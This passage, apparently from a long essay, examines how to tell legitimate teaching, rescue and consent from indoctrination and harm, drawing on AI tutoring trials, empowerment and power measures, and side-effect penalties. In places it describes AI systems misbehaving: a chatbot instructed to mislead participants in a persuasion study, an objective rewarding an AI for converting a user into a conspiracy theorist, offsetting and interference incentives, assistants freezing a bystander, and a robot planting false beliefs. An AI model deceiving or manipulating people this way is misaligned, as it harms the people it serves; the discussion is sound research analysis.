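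Deciding which beliefs to score is harder. Scoring only the speaker's sentences would miss misleading uses of the truth. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1 to 3 in the quarter of each study's misleading conversations that had the most accurate claims. The chatbot could leave out context, or pair two true facts to suggest a false conclusion. So we have to score the beliefs the listener ends up with. Averaging over them would let someone hide one important falsehood among a hundred trivial truths. Kanwal and Tran avoid this by applying the rule to each belief separately, but that would make it hard for a chemistry teacher to tell a class that electrons go round the nucleus like planets, which is false but helps pupils learn a good deal that is true. Weighing that error against the gains requires a view about which beliefs matter.

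### Whether evidence can still change the pupil's mind

A child who recites the right date for a battle because she is afraid of the teacher has a true belief, but her education has gone wrong. Philosophers of education usually place the fault in how people hold a belief, not in its content. Burtt (2007) draws on the philosopher Thomas Green, for whom indoctrination aims to establish beliefs that people will hold regardless of their truth, explanation or evidence. Harvey Siegel calls this a "non-evidential style of belief". His *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (2009) defends judging indoctrination by its effect on pupils rather than by the teacher's intentions, the methods or the kind of doctrine. This criterion suits a boundary theorist because the effect is a fact about the interior that an observer could in principle test.

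Siegel disagrees with Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who think that indoctrination produces closed minds. By this they mean that people are too emotionally attached to a belief to be able or willing to give due regard to reasons against it. The two accounts differ about a teacher who makes pupils lazy and credulous. These pupils aren't attached to their beliefs, but they never weigh reasons for them. Siegel is inclined to say this teacher has indoctrinated them, though he admits to conflicting intuitions. Both sides agree that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

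One could test pupils' openness by showing them evidence and seeing how their confidence changes. Suppose three pupils are each 90 per cent sure of something, and all see evidence that is nine times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, their confidence should drop to 50 per cent. The first pupil's confidence drops to that level. The second has an indoctrinated belief and stays at 90 per cent. The third treats every objection as a sign of being right and rises to about 99 per cent.

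A count of bits would class the third pupil as responsive, because the pupil's beliefs depend on the evidence, though in the wrong direction. So openness needs a standard of good reasoning, just as truth needed a way of matching beliefs to facts. Siegel argues similarly, without the mathematics, that open-mindedness doesn't guarantee good thinking, because someone can attend to every objection and still assess it badly. Probability theory supplies a standard for simple cases without referring to preferences.

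Good teaching makes people hard to persuade. A pupil who has seen the evidence that the Earth is round should hardly change their view after watching a flat-Earth video. An observer can't tell this pupil from a dogmatist without knowing what evidence each of them already has.

According to Big Think's *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it*, the philosopher Chris Ranalli calls content "epistemically insulating" if it includes the instruction that seriously questioning it is irrational or immoral. A sect might discourage questioning more subtly with a factual claim, by teaching its members that outsiders always lie. A member who believes this and reasons perfectly will give no weight to anything an outsider says, and so passes the test based on Bayes' theorem. But a bank does much the same when it teaches customers that anyone who phones to ask for their password is a fraudster.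 The difference is that the bank's claim is true and the sect's is false, so the test for openness has to be used together with the test for truth.

Openness alone would also excuse many lies. After Study 1, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. On average, then, the lies had left participants open to correction, though the correction came straight away, so this is weak evidence about lies that people have believed for years. In Study 4, participants who had heard the case against their theory also got a correction, and they kept most of what they had learned. Surviving correction still can't serve as a test for telling a lesson from a lie, because these results depended on the second chatbot being honest. One told to mislead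 would presumably have undone the lessons too.

Any test of this kind is hard to apply to young children, because they can't yet weigh evidence. Futility Closet's *Thinking* (2025) quotes a paradox from the philosopher C. J. B. Macmillan. Teachers want pupils to hold beliefs that are open to challenge, but to do so, pupils seem to need an unchallengeable belief in rational methods. Blog of the APA's *The Limits of Indoctrination Talk* (2026) says that children develop the ability to deliberate with an open mind through teaching. It adds that even bare classroom walls shape children, so a teacher can't avoid influencing them by doing less.

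One reply is to judge a five-year-old's lessons by how she reasons at fifteen. If she can then weigh reasons, including reasons against what she learned at five, those lessons were not indoctrination. This seems to me the right way to judge a whole education, but it is little help to a machine that has to decide today whether to interrupt a lesson.

### What the learner can do once the tutor has gone

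A tutor can tell a pupil only the truth and leave the pupil's mind open without teaching anything. Trials of AI tutors have measured this by testing pupils without the tutor. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school, pupils had four 90-minute sessions, each with a lesson, a practice period and then an exam without any help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, and another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

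Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice, and those with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17 per cent worse than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group did about the same. Most GPT Base users had simply asked for the answer, and the answers GPT Base gave were right only 51 per cent of the time. These pupils still thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high achievers were too optimistic. A system that relied on pupils' own opinions would have missed the loss, so in this case a measure that doesn't depend on what people say they want works better than one that does.

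Wrong answers can't fully explain why learners do worse after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5, which had the correct solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who had never had it. The researchers' method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated that gap. A larger replication with a fairer exclusion rule found 71 per cent for those who had used the AI and 77 per cent for those who hadn't.

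In the replication, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as those without AI. The two groups had done equally well on a test beforehand. But they chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between the people in each group.

Other trials have found that AI helps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted among students who had used the AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them, though again the students chose how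 to use it. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos among 2,383 students. The researchers invited students at random from all subjects and tested them on new questions modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. AI tutoring raised unaided scores by about 6 points more than the videos did, and its effect over the whole test was statistically equivalent to that of human tutoring.

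In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science, an exam taken in England at about 16, scored 2.56 marks higher with an AI tutor than with their usual revision. Nearly a third dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without AI, which makes the result less certain. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), university students learning to write proofs got better homework marks with AI but did no better in an exam without it. They averaged 69.95, against 71.52 for students who hadn't yet had access, a difference that could be chance.

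An accurate answer and an accurate hint are equally true, and neither makes the pupil less open-minded, but they can leave the pupil able to do different things. Retained ability can therefore differ even when truth and openness do not. An observer can measure this difference with an exam, without relying on the pupil's own account.

Someone still has to choose which skills to test. Fractions are a reasonable choice for a school, but an accountant who has forgotten long division because she owns a calculator has not obviously been harmed. Whether teaching counts as a benefit also depends on the baseline. GPT Base pupils did worse than pupils who practised with textbooks, but they may well have known more mathematics after the session than before it, so GPT Base might count as a benefit compared with no lesson at all.

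Whether learners retain an ability also doesn't show whether they were indoctrinated. A sect can train its members to speak well in public, memorize long texts and win arguments with strangers, and they keep these skills when the preacher is absent.

### Rules for changing what people want

Teachers also change what pupils want. A good literature teacher leaves some of the class wanting to read, but a recruiter for a violent movement also leaves people with new desires. Critch asks when it is good for experience to change someone's preferences, and whether the question makes sense. He points out that beliefs have good rules for when they should change, such as Bayes' theorem. If preferences had similar rules, people could ask an AI to respect those rules. But he doesn't know where they could come from, other than our own preferences about which rules to use.

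Critch begins by asking what changes in preference are for. He considers it useful that people's preferences can change. People who share preferences cooperate more easily, and in practice both beliefs and preferences "slosh around" between people without much regard for principle. He compares this to an embryo, whose cells are little more than bags of water and protein gradients but together build a human body. The biologist Michael Levin studies how cells do this partly by opening gap junctions, channels between neighbouring cells. These openings let groups of cells make decisions together, and they also play a part in the formation and destruction of cancer. Critch hopes that the way embryonic cells open, close and build boundaries could show when people should let their preferences influence each other.

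The comparison with an embryo is a good reason not to treat every change of preference as damage, since an embryo would not develop far if its cells never opened to each other. But biologists can judge whether cells have cooperated well because they know what a healthy body looks like, and nobody has a comparable plan for a society. A sect whose members all want the same things cooperates very smoothly, so it would meet a standard based on cooperation alone. Requiring the right kind of cooperation would still leave us without a rule for when preferences may be changed.

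### Choosing which self should judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an AI with complete information about how a person would evaluate every action in every state of mind, and about how the AI's own actions would change that state of mind.

Their main example is Bob, whom the AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, so the first exposure scores −100. Once converted, he would want to see more, so each further exposure scores +100. If the AI adds up how Bob feels at each moment, the total for converting him is positive from the third step onwards. If it uses only his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, even pulling him back if he begins to drift away.

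Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is fine if the person finally approves |
| The person at the start | Early preferences get locked in, or the person ends up in a life they now hate |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on that course, and bad influence is still possible |
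| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait looks good, and the AI can't plan |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make a value judgement |
| Every version that could arise, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

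The pattern arises because, if the later person's approval counts, the AI can earn it by producing a person who approves. If it doesn't count, or if every earlier self has a veto, the AI gets no credit for changes that only the later person can appreciate, and much of education consists of such changes.

Suppose a girl hates her first piano lesson, which scores −100, and then comes to love playing, so that each later lesson scores +100. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so an objective either favours both her lessons and his conversion or rules out both. Carroll and colleagues noticed that a different story with the same mathematics as their own example can make the influence seem desirable, so the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective. This is close to the relabelling argument, except that here even a machine with complete information about preferences can't tell the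 cases apart.

Kanwal and Tran, writing two years later, point out that doing nothing always passes the last test in the table, which makes the test very conservative. They would instead limit how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would have done. This would prevent sudden conversions, but it doesn't restrict the direction of a change. If the girl and Bob change by the same amount at the same speed, the limit would allow both changes or neither.

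Truth can separate those two cases, because Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs about the world and the girl's love of the piano does not. A machine that checked for factual errors could object to his conversion without deciding whether conspiracy theories are a worse interest than music. But many changes in what people want don't depend on any mistake. Someone can learn to love gambling while knowing the odds exactly, listening to every argument against it and becoming a better card player. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course includes addiction or discrimination. They conclude that a model that includes changes in preference needs further normative commitments about which changes are improvements.

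## Rescue: counting what a person is able to do

An exam measures only the skills that somebody has chosen to test. Counting everything a person is able to do would avoid that choice. An intervention would then help people if it left them able to do more, and harm them if it left them able to do less. Rescue fits this proposal well, because a drowning swimmer can do almost nothing about what happens next, but once back on the beach, the swimmer can go home, go to work or get back in the water.

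### Influence in the other direction

In 2005 the researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind, which they called empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their definition as the largest possible mutual information between a series of actions and what the agent observes just afterwards:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

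Here A is the series of actions, S′ is the later observation, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions. Empowerment is the channel capacity from actions to later observations. If eight actions reliably lead to eight different results, empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. It is zero if all eight lead to the same result, or if the result is random whatever the person does.

Infiltration measures the environment's influence on a person, and empowerment measures influence in the other direction. Taking the maximum also avoids a weakness of infiltration, which misses a poisoner whose behaviour never varies. Empowerment depends on what people could do, so locking the door reduces it even for someone who never goes out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. An attacker who deafens someone would therefore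 usually lower the victim's empowerment, a harm that the survival test could miss.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, offered the measure as a substitute for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and preserve itself. Salge and Polani doubted that a robot could reliably interpret a word like "harm", so they replaced each law with a quantity for the robot to maximise: the person's empowerment, the person's influence over what the robot senses, and the robot's own empowerment. In one simulation, a laser that can't hurt the robot blocks a person's way. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would stand there, though nobody has told it where the person wants to go.

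Salge and Polani don't present this as a complete account of ethical behaviour. The robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and they point out that the choice of sensors in that model determines which abilities the robot protects. If the model includes only the person's position, the robot will protect only their freedom to move.

Empowerment also includes influence over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three moves and might have any of four goals. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each move. That gives eight choices per move, so empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach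 any of the goals. There are then only 13 possible outcomes, because the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or reach none, and empowerment is about 3.7 bits. A machine that maximised empowerment would therefore provide the switches and block the goals.

### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by counting goals that a person could attain. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the swimmer is at home. The robot needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but it doesn't estimate which goals a particular person actually has. For each possible goal g, it calculates

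C(g) = 1 if the goal is already met, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C(g) one step later

So C(g) is the chance that the person would attain g by pursuing it, reduced slightly by the discount γ for each step of delay. The person's power is then

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals.

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from axioms. Power depends only on how attainable the goals are. It rises whenever a goal becomes more attainable, and adding an unattainable goal doesn't change it. It also rises if a goal that is already fairly attainable becomes more so at the expense of a less attainable one, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. If someone's life consists of two independent parts, their total power is the sum of their power in each part, which produces the logarithm. Some more technical conditions determine the rest of the formula.

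Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, because each goal adds 1 to the sum. Less certain goals add much less. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, eight goals that each succeed half the time add a quarter each, for a total of 2 and a power of 1 bit. A prisoner with four certain goals has 2 bits, and so by this measure has more power than a free person with those eight uncertain ones.

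One version of the relabelling argument does not apply to the new measure. Suppose a vandal rewires a wheelchair's joystick so that each of its four directions moves the chair in one of the other three. The four movements still lead to four different results, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. But if the rider keeps steering as before, the chair never goes where the rider intends, and Heitzig and Potham's measure falls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that no quantity unaffected by relabelling the goals can guarantee that people attain them.

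### The swimmer and the jailer

Suppose a drowning swimmer has only one outcome left. A passer-by pulls him out, and he could then do any of eight things that evening. The passer-by then locks him in a cellar, where he can do only four. If each outcome is a goal and we ignore the discount for delay, his power is as follows.

| Situation | Outcomes he can choose | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Drowning | 1 | 0 bits |
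| Rescued and free | 8 | 3 bits |
| Rescued, then locked up | 4 | 2 bits |

The passer-by has given him 2 bits compared with drowning and taken away 1 bit compared with freedom. To say whether he has been helped or harmed, we need a baseline. (Definitions of harm that use a utility function instead of options need one too.)

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for machines that are supposed to avoid unnecessary damage. The first is the world as it was when the machine started. The second, the inaction baseline, is the world as it would be now if the machine had never done anything. The third, the stepwise baseline, is the world as it would be if the machine had done nothing instead of its latest action. The swimmer is drowning in the first baseline and has drowned in the second, so by either measure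 the jailer appears to have helped the swimmer by 2 bits. Under the stepwise baseline, the rescue is a gain of 3 bits and locking the door is a loss of 1.

The stepwise result seems right, but it depends on how one divides the actions. If a prison ship picks the swimmer up, rescuing and imprisoning him may be a single action, which gains him 2 bits.

The stepwise baseline also handles delayed effects badly. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of a machine that opens a door to leave a house, where the wind will knock over a vase unless the machine closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the machine does nothing, so the baseline adds no penalty for leaving it open. Similarly, a surgeon who cut open a knee and then went home would get no penalty for leaving, because by then the bleeding would happen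 by default. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing from the start. This baseline penalizes the surgeon for leaving, but it again fails to penalize the jailer.

They had rejected the same baseline in 2018 because of a problem they called offsetting. A machine gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The machine can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. If the penalty treated a swimmer's survival as a deviation in the same way, a machine rewarded for rescuing him would have a reason to throw him back in afterwards.

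### Taking away the sandwich

Protecting options can also mean stopping people from using them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, illustrated this problem, which she calls interference, with the example of someone about to eat a sandwich. Once the sandwich is eaten, nobody can do anything else with it, so a machine rewarded for keeping options open has an incentive to take it away before the person eats it.

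Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere by imagining a machine with no task, rewarded only for what it could still do later. The machine has this incentive if any course of action would earn it more reward than the default, such as doing nothing. In their test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. A machine with the simple reward for future options interfered.

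The fix is to compare the machine with an imaginary copy that starts from the default course of events. The machine gets credit for a future task only if the copy could complete it too. The copy couldn't use a sandwich that the person had already eaten, so the machine gains nothing by saving it. This provably removes the incentive to interfere when no chance is involved, and the modified machine left the sushi alone.

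But the same change removes the reward for rescue. If the swimmer would drown by default, no future task that needs him alive earns any credit, and the machine does equally well whether or not it throws him a rope. This may be acceptable for a boundary theory, which must allow rescue but need not require it. It isn't acceptable if the measure counts every difference from the baseline as damage, as one measure Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2018 does, because that measure would penalise a rescue for the options it creates. Their preferred measure penalises only lost options.

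Krakovna's measures count the machine's own options. Counting the eater's options instead doesn't solve the problem, because she can eat the sandwich, save it or give it away only until she eats it. Krakovna said in the interview that empowerment has this problem too.

Heitzig and Potham find a milder form of it in their own measure. Before carrying out an irreversible order, their robot may ask for confirmation, partly because people make mistakes and partly because waiting leaves them able to change their minds. It eventually obeys, since people who never got what they ordered would have no power. In their example, where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, it asks once.

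### A person about to jump

Suppose a woman is about to jump from a bridge and a passer-by holds on to her. She can do less for the next few minutes, so the restraint counts as a harm over a short enough period. But if she would otherwise have died, the restraint leaves her able to do far more over the following year.

Lengthening the period is not enough to justify restraining her, however. Empowerment counts everything she could do, and if nobody holds her she could still walk away and live for decades, so jumping is one more option. Salge and Polani note that an agent may benefit from having the option to jump off a cliff without ever using it. To conclude that restraint is justified, a machine must predict that she will jump and then count the options she would have left.

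Suppose she has 3 bits of power while she is free and none while somebody holds her. If somebody holds her for an hour, the urge to jump passes. If nobody does, she jumps with probability p within that hour. We can add up her power hour by hour.

Over one hour, restraint takes 3 bits from her. Over ten hours, it takes 3 bits in the first hour and preserves an expected 3p bits in each of the other nine, so it helps her if p is more than 1/9. Over thirty years, or about 263,000 hours, it helps if p is more than about 1 in 263,000. The calculation would never justify holding anyone if the period were very short, but over thirty years it would justify holding a great many people who had no intention of jumping.

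Salge and Polani acknowledge that the fixed period over which their robot looks ahead is a critical limitation. Their robot might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would need to look much further ahead to accept a loss of freedom now for a later benefit. Heitzig and Potham gradually discount future power instead of using a fixed period. They expect their robot to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't use them.

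That is a sensible policy, but it fits awkwardly with their decision not to estimate anyone's actual goals. A woman who has climbed over a railing is in danger mainly because of what she is trying to do. The robot could use statistics on how people in that position behave, but if it draws conclusions about her in particular from what she says or does, it is estimating her goals.

### Helping one person at another's expense

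A rescuer can also increase one person's options by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using computer-generated worlds on five-by-five grids. A user and a bystander moved towards goals, while an assistant that could move boxes learned to help the user. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They calculated empowerment from how people actually move, without taking the maximum over all the ways they could move.

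An assistant disempowered the bystander if it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
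| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The full range was therefore 27 to 96 per cent, but only 27 to 56 per cent for the assistants that increased empowerment. In the bottom row, assistants that served the user's goal were far more likely to disempower the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants froze the bystander to stop it from getting in the way. The assistants that increased empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

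In some layouts, an assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved it because doing so wouldn't help the user. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. It presumably wouldn't have counted if the comparison had been with an assistant that did nothing, so this result also depends on the baseline.

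Yang and colleagues then trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But users reached their goals less often, and the measure did not determine how much weight each person should get.

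Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. Under one setting they allow, reducing one person from 1 bit of power to none outweighs any gain to three others who started with 1 bit each. They chose this weighting to protect the weakest, and they call the numbers that control such trade-offs normative parameters.

### Anaesthetics, promises and implants

Neither a patient under general anaesthetic nor a traveller drugged by a robber can do anything while the drug lasts, and both have lost the same amount of power. Measuring over a longer period can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the patient has 3 bits of power before a hip operation, none during two hours under anaesthetic, and 4 bits afterwards. Compared with staying at 3 bits, she loses a total of 6 bits over the two hours and gains 1 bit for each hour afterwards, so she is better off after six more hours. The traveller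 has no such gain after the drug wears off.

The calculation shows why she needed the operation but not why she needed the anaesthetic. If the surgeon strapped her down and operated while she was awake, she would still be unable to do anything for two hours and would be just as mobile later. Pain affects the total only if the list of goals includes freedom from pain, and then that is one goal among many. Sedating a dying man in his last days counts as a loss, because he never wakes up to use any options it gives him.

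A person who makes a promise reduces her own options. Suppose a woman who could spend Saturday in any of eight ways promises to help a friend move house, which leaves her with four. If she can easily break the promise, all eight remain possible and the measure does not change. If the promise binds her, she loses 1 bit, just as she would if a stranger had blocked the other four options. A machine that protected her power might therefore stop her from making the promise.

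A defender can reply that the power to make binding promises is valuable, since someone without it can't get a mortgage. Heitzig and Potham make a similar point about their robot, which would commit itself to predictable behaviour because people can plan better when they know what it will do. This reply justifies promises that bring the promiser something in return, or that help others enough to make up for the promiser's loss, but not a promise to sit with a friend who can no longer notice, because that promise reduces the promiser's options without increasing anyone else's.

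The same reasoning can justify lies. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, when correct beliefs would make everyone's goals harder to attain.

Forced enhancement is harder to rule out, because it increases what a person can do. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for people's mistakes, and they note that a robot could have an incentive to create situations where people act more rationally. Teaching would do this, and a brain implant might too. Suppose a man has eight goals, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and an implant would raise each chance to 90 per cent. With ζ = 2, his power would rise from 1 bit to 2.7 bits.

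If he might also want to achieve any of these things without an implant, there are sixteen goals. Forcing the implant on him makes eight of them impossible but still leaves him with 2.7 bits. While he is deciding whether to accept an offer of the implant, all sixteen are open to him, and he has about 3.1 bits. Offering the implant therefore scores higher than imposing it, without any rule about consent. But if he refuses for good, he goes back to 1 bit. A robot that predicted his refusal and counted a long enough stretch of his future would score higher by operating before he could refuse, just as the passer-by scored higher by holding on to the woman on the bridge.

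### Whether all goals count the same

Heitzig and Potham's equal treatment of goals is less neutral than it looks, because their count depends on how finely one divides the goals. Suppose the jailer gives the rescued swimmer sixteen books. If each choice of book counts as a separate goal, the swimmer has 4 × 16 = 64 combinations, or 6 bits of power, while a free man whose list has only the original eight outcomes has 3 bits.

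Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, they suggest treating every possible state of the world as one goal. That removes the separate list, but a person or training process still has to determine which differences between states the model records. If the model distinguishes between books but not between towns, the cellar will score too high.

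Even with a list that everyone accepted, equal counting would allow some abductions. Suppose kidnappers take a man from his village, where he had eight options, to a city where he has sixteen, and make sure he can never go back. He gains 1 bit. He may have lost everyone he loves, but the axioms don't allow the measure to depend on which goals he has lost. This is a serious failure, because the measure was required to tell rescue from abduction.

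Heitzig and Potham defend this way of counting by arguing that people's goals change, that observers can't reliably identify them from behaviour, and that predictions about them are always uncertain. A robot that protects people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals doesn't have to guess any one person's goals correctly. The robot would also maximise human power only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss something important. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible goals from large language models' general knowledge of human goals, which would require statistics about people but little information about any particular person.

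This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it isn't neutral. Treating a choice of book as equal to a choice of where to live is a judgement about what matters, and so is using a list based on what people generally want. Krakovna told AXRP that she doubted whether any useful measure of a machine's impact could be independent of values. She cited the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of a machine that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People won't mind if the water is ordinary, but they may mind a good deal if it is special in some way. The machine can't determine whether the spill matters without some information about what people care about.

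Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the goals it thinks they have. Such a robot could recognise that the kidnapped man had lost the life he wanted, but only if it had learned what he wanted.

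## What consent adds, and what happens when it cannot be given

Consent can change the moral and legal standing of an act without changing the act itself. The kidnappers could have asked the man whether he wanted to move to the city. If he had said yes, knowing that he could never go back and free to refuse, the same journey would not have wronged him, even though he would have arrived with the same sixteen options and the same bits would have crossed his boundary.

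No measurement of the act alone can detect consent. Suppose two patients are under general anaesthetic for the same operation. One agreed to it yesterday, and nobody asked the other. Infiltration, prediction error, life expectancy, organ function and the goals each patient can later attain could all be equal, and any score calculated from them would then be equal too. The two cases do differ physically, since the patient who agreed has a memory of the conversation and there is a form with her signature. But neither the memory nor the form affects the operation, so a measure would have to record them separately.

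### The conversation beforehand

A defender could start the measurement a day earlier, so that it includes the exchange between surgeon and patient. Suppose patients are equally likely to say yes or no. The table shows, for each of three surgeons, the mutual information between the patient's answer and the surgeon's subsequent action, and what would happen if someone forced the answer to be no.

| Surgeon's policy | Information between answer and operation | After a forced "no" |
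|---|---|---|
| Operates on those who agree | 1 bit | No operation |
| Operates on everyone | 0 bits | Operation |
| Operates on those who refuse | 1 bit | Operation |

Mutual information distinguishes the surgeon who ignores the patient's answer from the other two, but not the surgeon who obeys it from the one who does the opposite. The causal test in the last column distinguishes all three, because it checks whether the patient had a veto. It also works if every patient agrees, when the mutual information would be zero for all three surgeons. The observer must know which answer means refusal, but can learn that from how people use the words, without knowing what is good for anyone. This test seems better than checking whether a patient's decision rule was running, which was a weaker form of consent.

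For consent to be valid, the patient needs more than a veto and must also have been properly informed, capable of deciding and free from pressure. The Belmont Report, a research code, similarly lists information, comprehension and voluntariness. Critch recommends it in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* on the grounds that the scientific establishment is already a kind of superhuman intelligence. Respect for autonomy is one of the most strongly codified principles for how it may treat the people it experiments on, and the code has legal force. The comparison is good, but each item on the Belmont list requires knowledge about the person that nobody can get by counting bits.

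A doctor can't tell a patient everything, and which facts matter depends partly on the patient. A 1 per cent risk of a numb fingertip is a detail to most people, but a violinist might refuse the operation because of it. Capacity needs a standard too, because a delirious man or a three-year-old can say yes without being able to weigh the choice. People with capacity may make decisions that others find foolish, so the standard can't be whether the patient gives the answer the doctor thinks best.

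Pressure is the hardest of the three to define physically. Suppose a doctor will treat a woman's infection only if she joins a drug trial. This is a threat if he already has a duty to treat her, but closer to an offer if she has no claim on him and he is proposing an exchange. His words, and her chances of recovery with and without his help, may be the same in both cases. The cases differ in what she was entitled to beforehand, so the baseline here is moral.

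The Belmont Report also requires more than consent. It has separate principles of beneficence and justice, and it calls for extra protection for people who can't make their own decisions.

### A cure for a sleeping guest

A harmless cure can still wrong the person who gets it. Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, imagines a man, Farad, staying the night at his friend Edith's flat. Farad has far too much oxygen in his blood, and it is damaging his organs. While he sleeps, Edith sucks almost all the oxygen out of his room without going in. This lowers his blood oxygen and corrects the damage to his organs.

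Edith hasn't touched or harmed Farad, but Douglas thinks she has infringed his right against interference with his body, though perhaps permissibly. One sign of this is that she had good reason to ask him first. In a companion case, a host does the same thing to a healthy guest and damages many of his organs. A test based on survival or normal function would easily distinguish the two hosts, but Edith would pass it, so it would miss whatever she did wrong. Douglas makes the same point about a doctor who secretly gives someone an effective vaccine with no side effects.

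He defines bodily trespass by two conditions. First, somebody touches a person's body, or significantly alters it by a process that doesn't go through the person's mind. Second, the person has a right against this and has neither waived it, for example by valid consent, nor forfeited it by doing wrong. The physical condition is close to what a boundary measure is meant to capture, but the measures tried so far include nothing that corresponds to the condition about rights.

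Even the physical condition is unsettled. If a woman truthfully warns her neighbour that a lion is loose, his stress hormones surge, but Douglas doubts that she has trespassed on his body. He is less sure about a host who plays the sound of frying onions to make a sleeping guest salivate. The sound works through the guest's mind, yet it seems arbitrary to excuse it and condemn a magnet that stimulates the salivary glands directly. Douglas leaves the case unresolved because the obvious ways of widening the definition may also count warning about the lion or wearing perfume on a date as trespass.

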